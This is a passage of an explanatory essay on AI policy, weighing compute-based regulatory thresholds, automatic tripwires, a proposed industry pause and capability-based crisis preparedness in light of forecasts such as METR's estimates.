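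Acting early has already caused some difficulty. Several governments decided which models to regulate by setting thresholds for the computing power used in training. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which these thresholds don't count. Developers have had less trouble acting on incomplete evidence. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If the fear was mistaken, they could remove the safeguards more easily than a parliament can rewrite a law.

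*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues against turning indicators of progress into automatic tripwires, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people will dispute what it means to cross one, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. It recommends that governments follow a range of indicators and interpret them as they change. Naam has doubts about the forecasts themselves. To address them, Naam proposes that Anthropic and other companies publish as much about their internal use of AI as OpenAI has.

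Lifland and colleagues think there is no time to wait until a threshold is crossed. They call for the whole industry to pause or substantially slow down, and for an international agreement to follow. They argue that companies are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* also favours acting early, but argues that any one scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted. It therefore recommends that governments build abilities that would help in many scenarios and decide in advance who will act and with what authority. With those preparations in place, if-then rules don't need a predicted date.

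The objection to automatic tripwires is convincing for severe measures. Lifland and colleagues' case for a pause relies most heavily on one estimate, and most of the best evidence for it is secret. METR itself would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Automatically stopping the industry on such an estimate would be hard to defend if the figure later fell to 1.4. But the uncertainty is a weaker reason to delay preparation. A government that hires specialists and decides who would be in charge loses little if the forecasts are wrong by a year, and it can't do either quickly once a test has found the capability.
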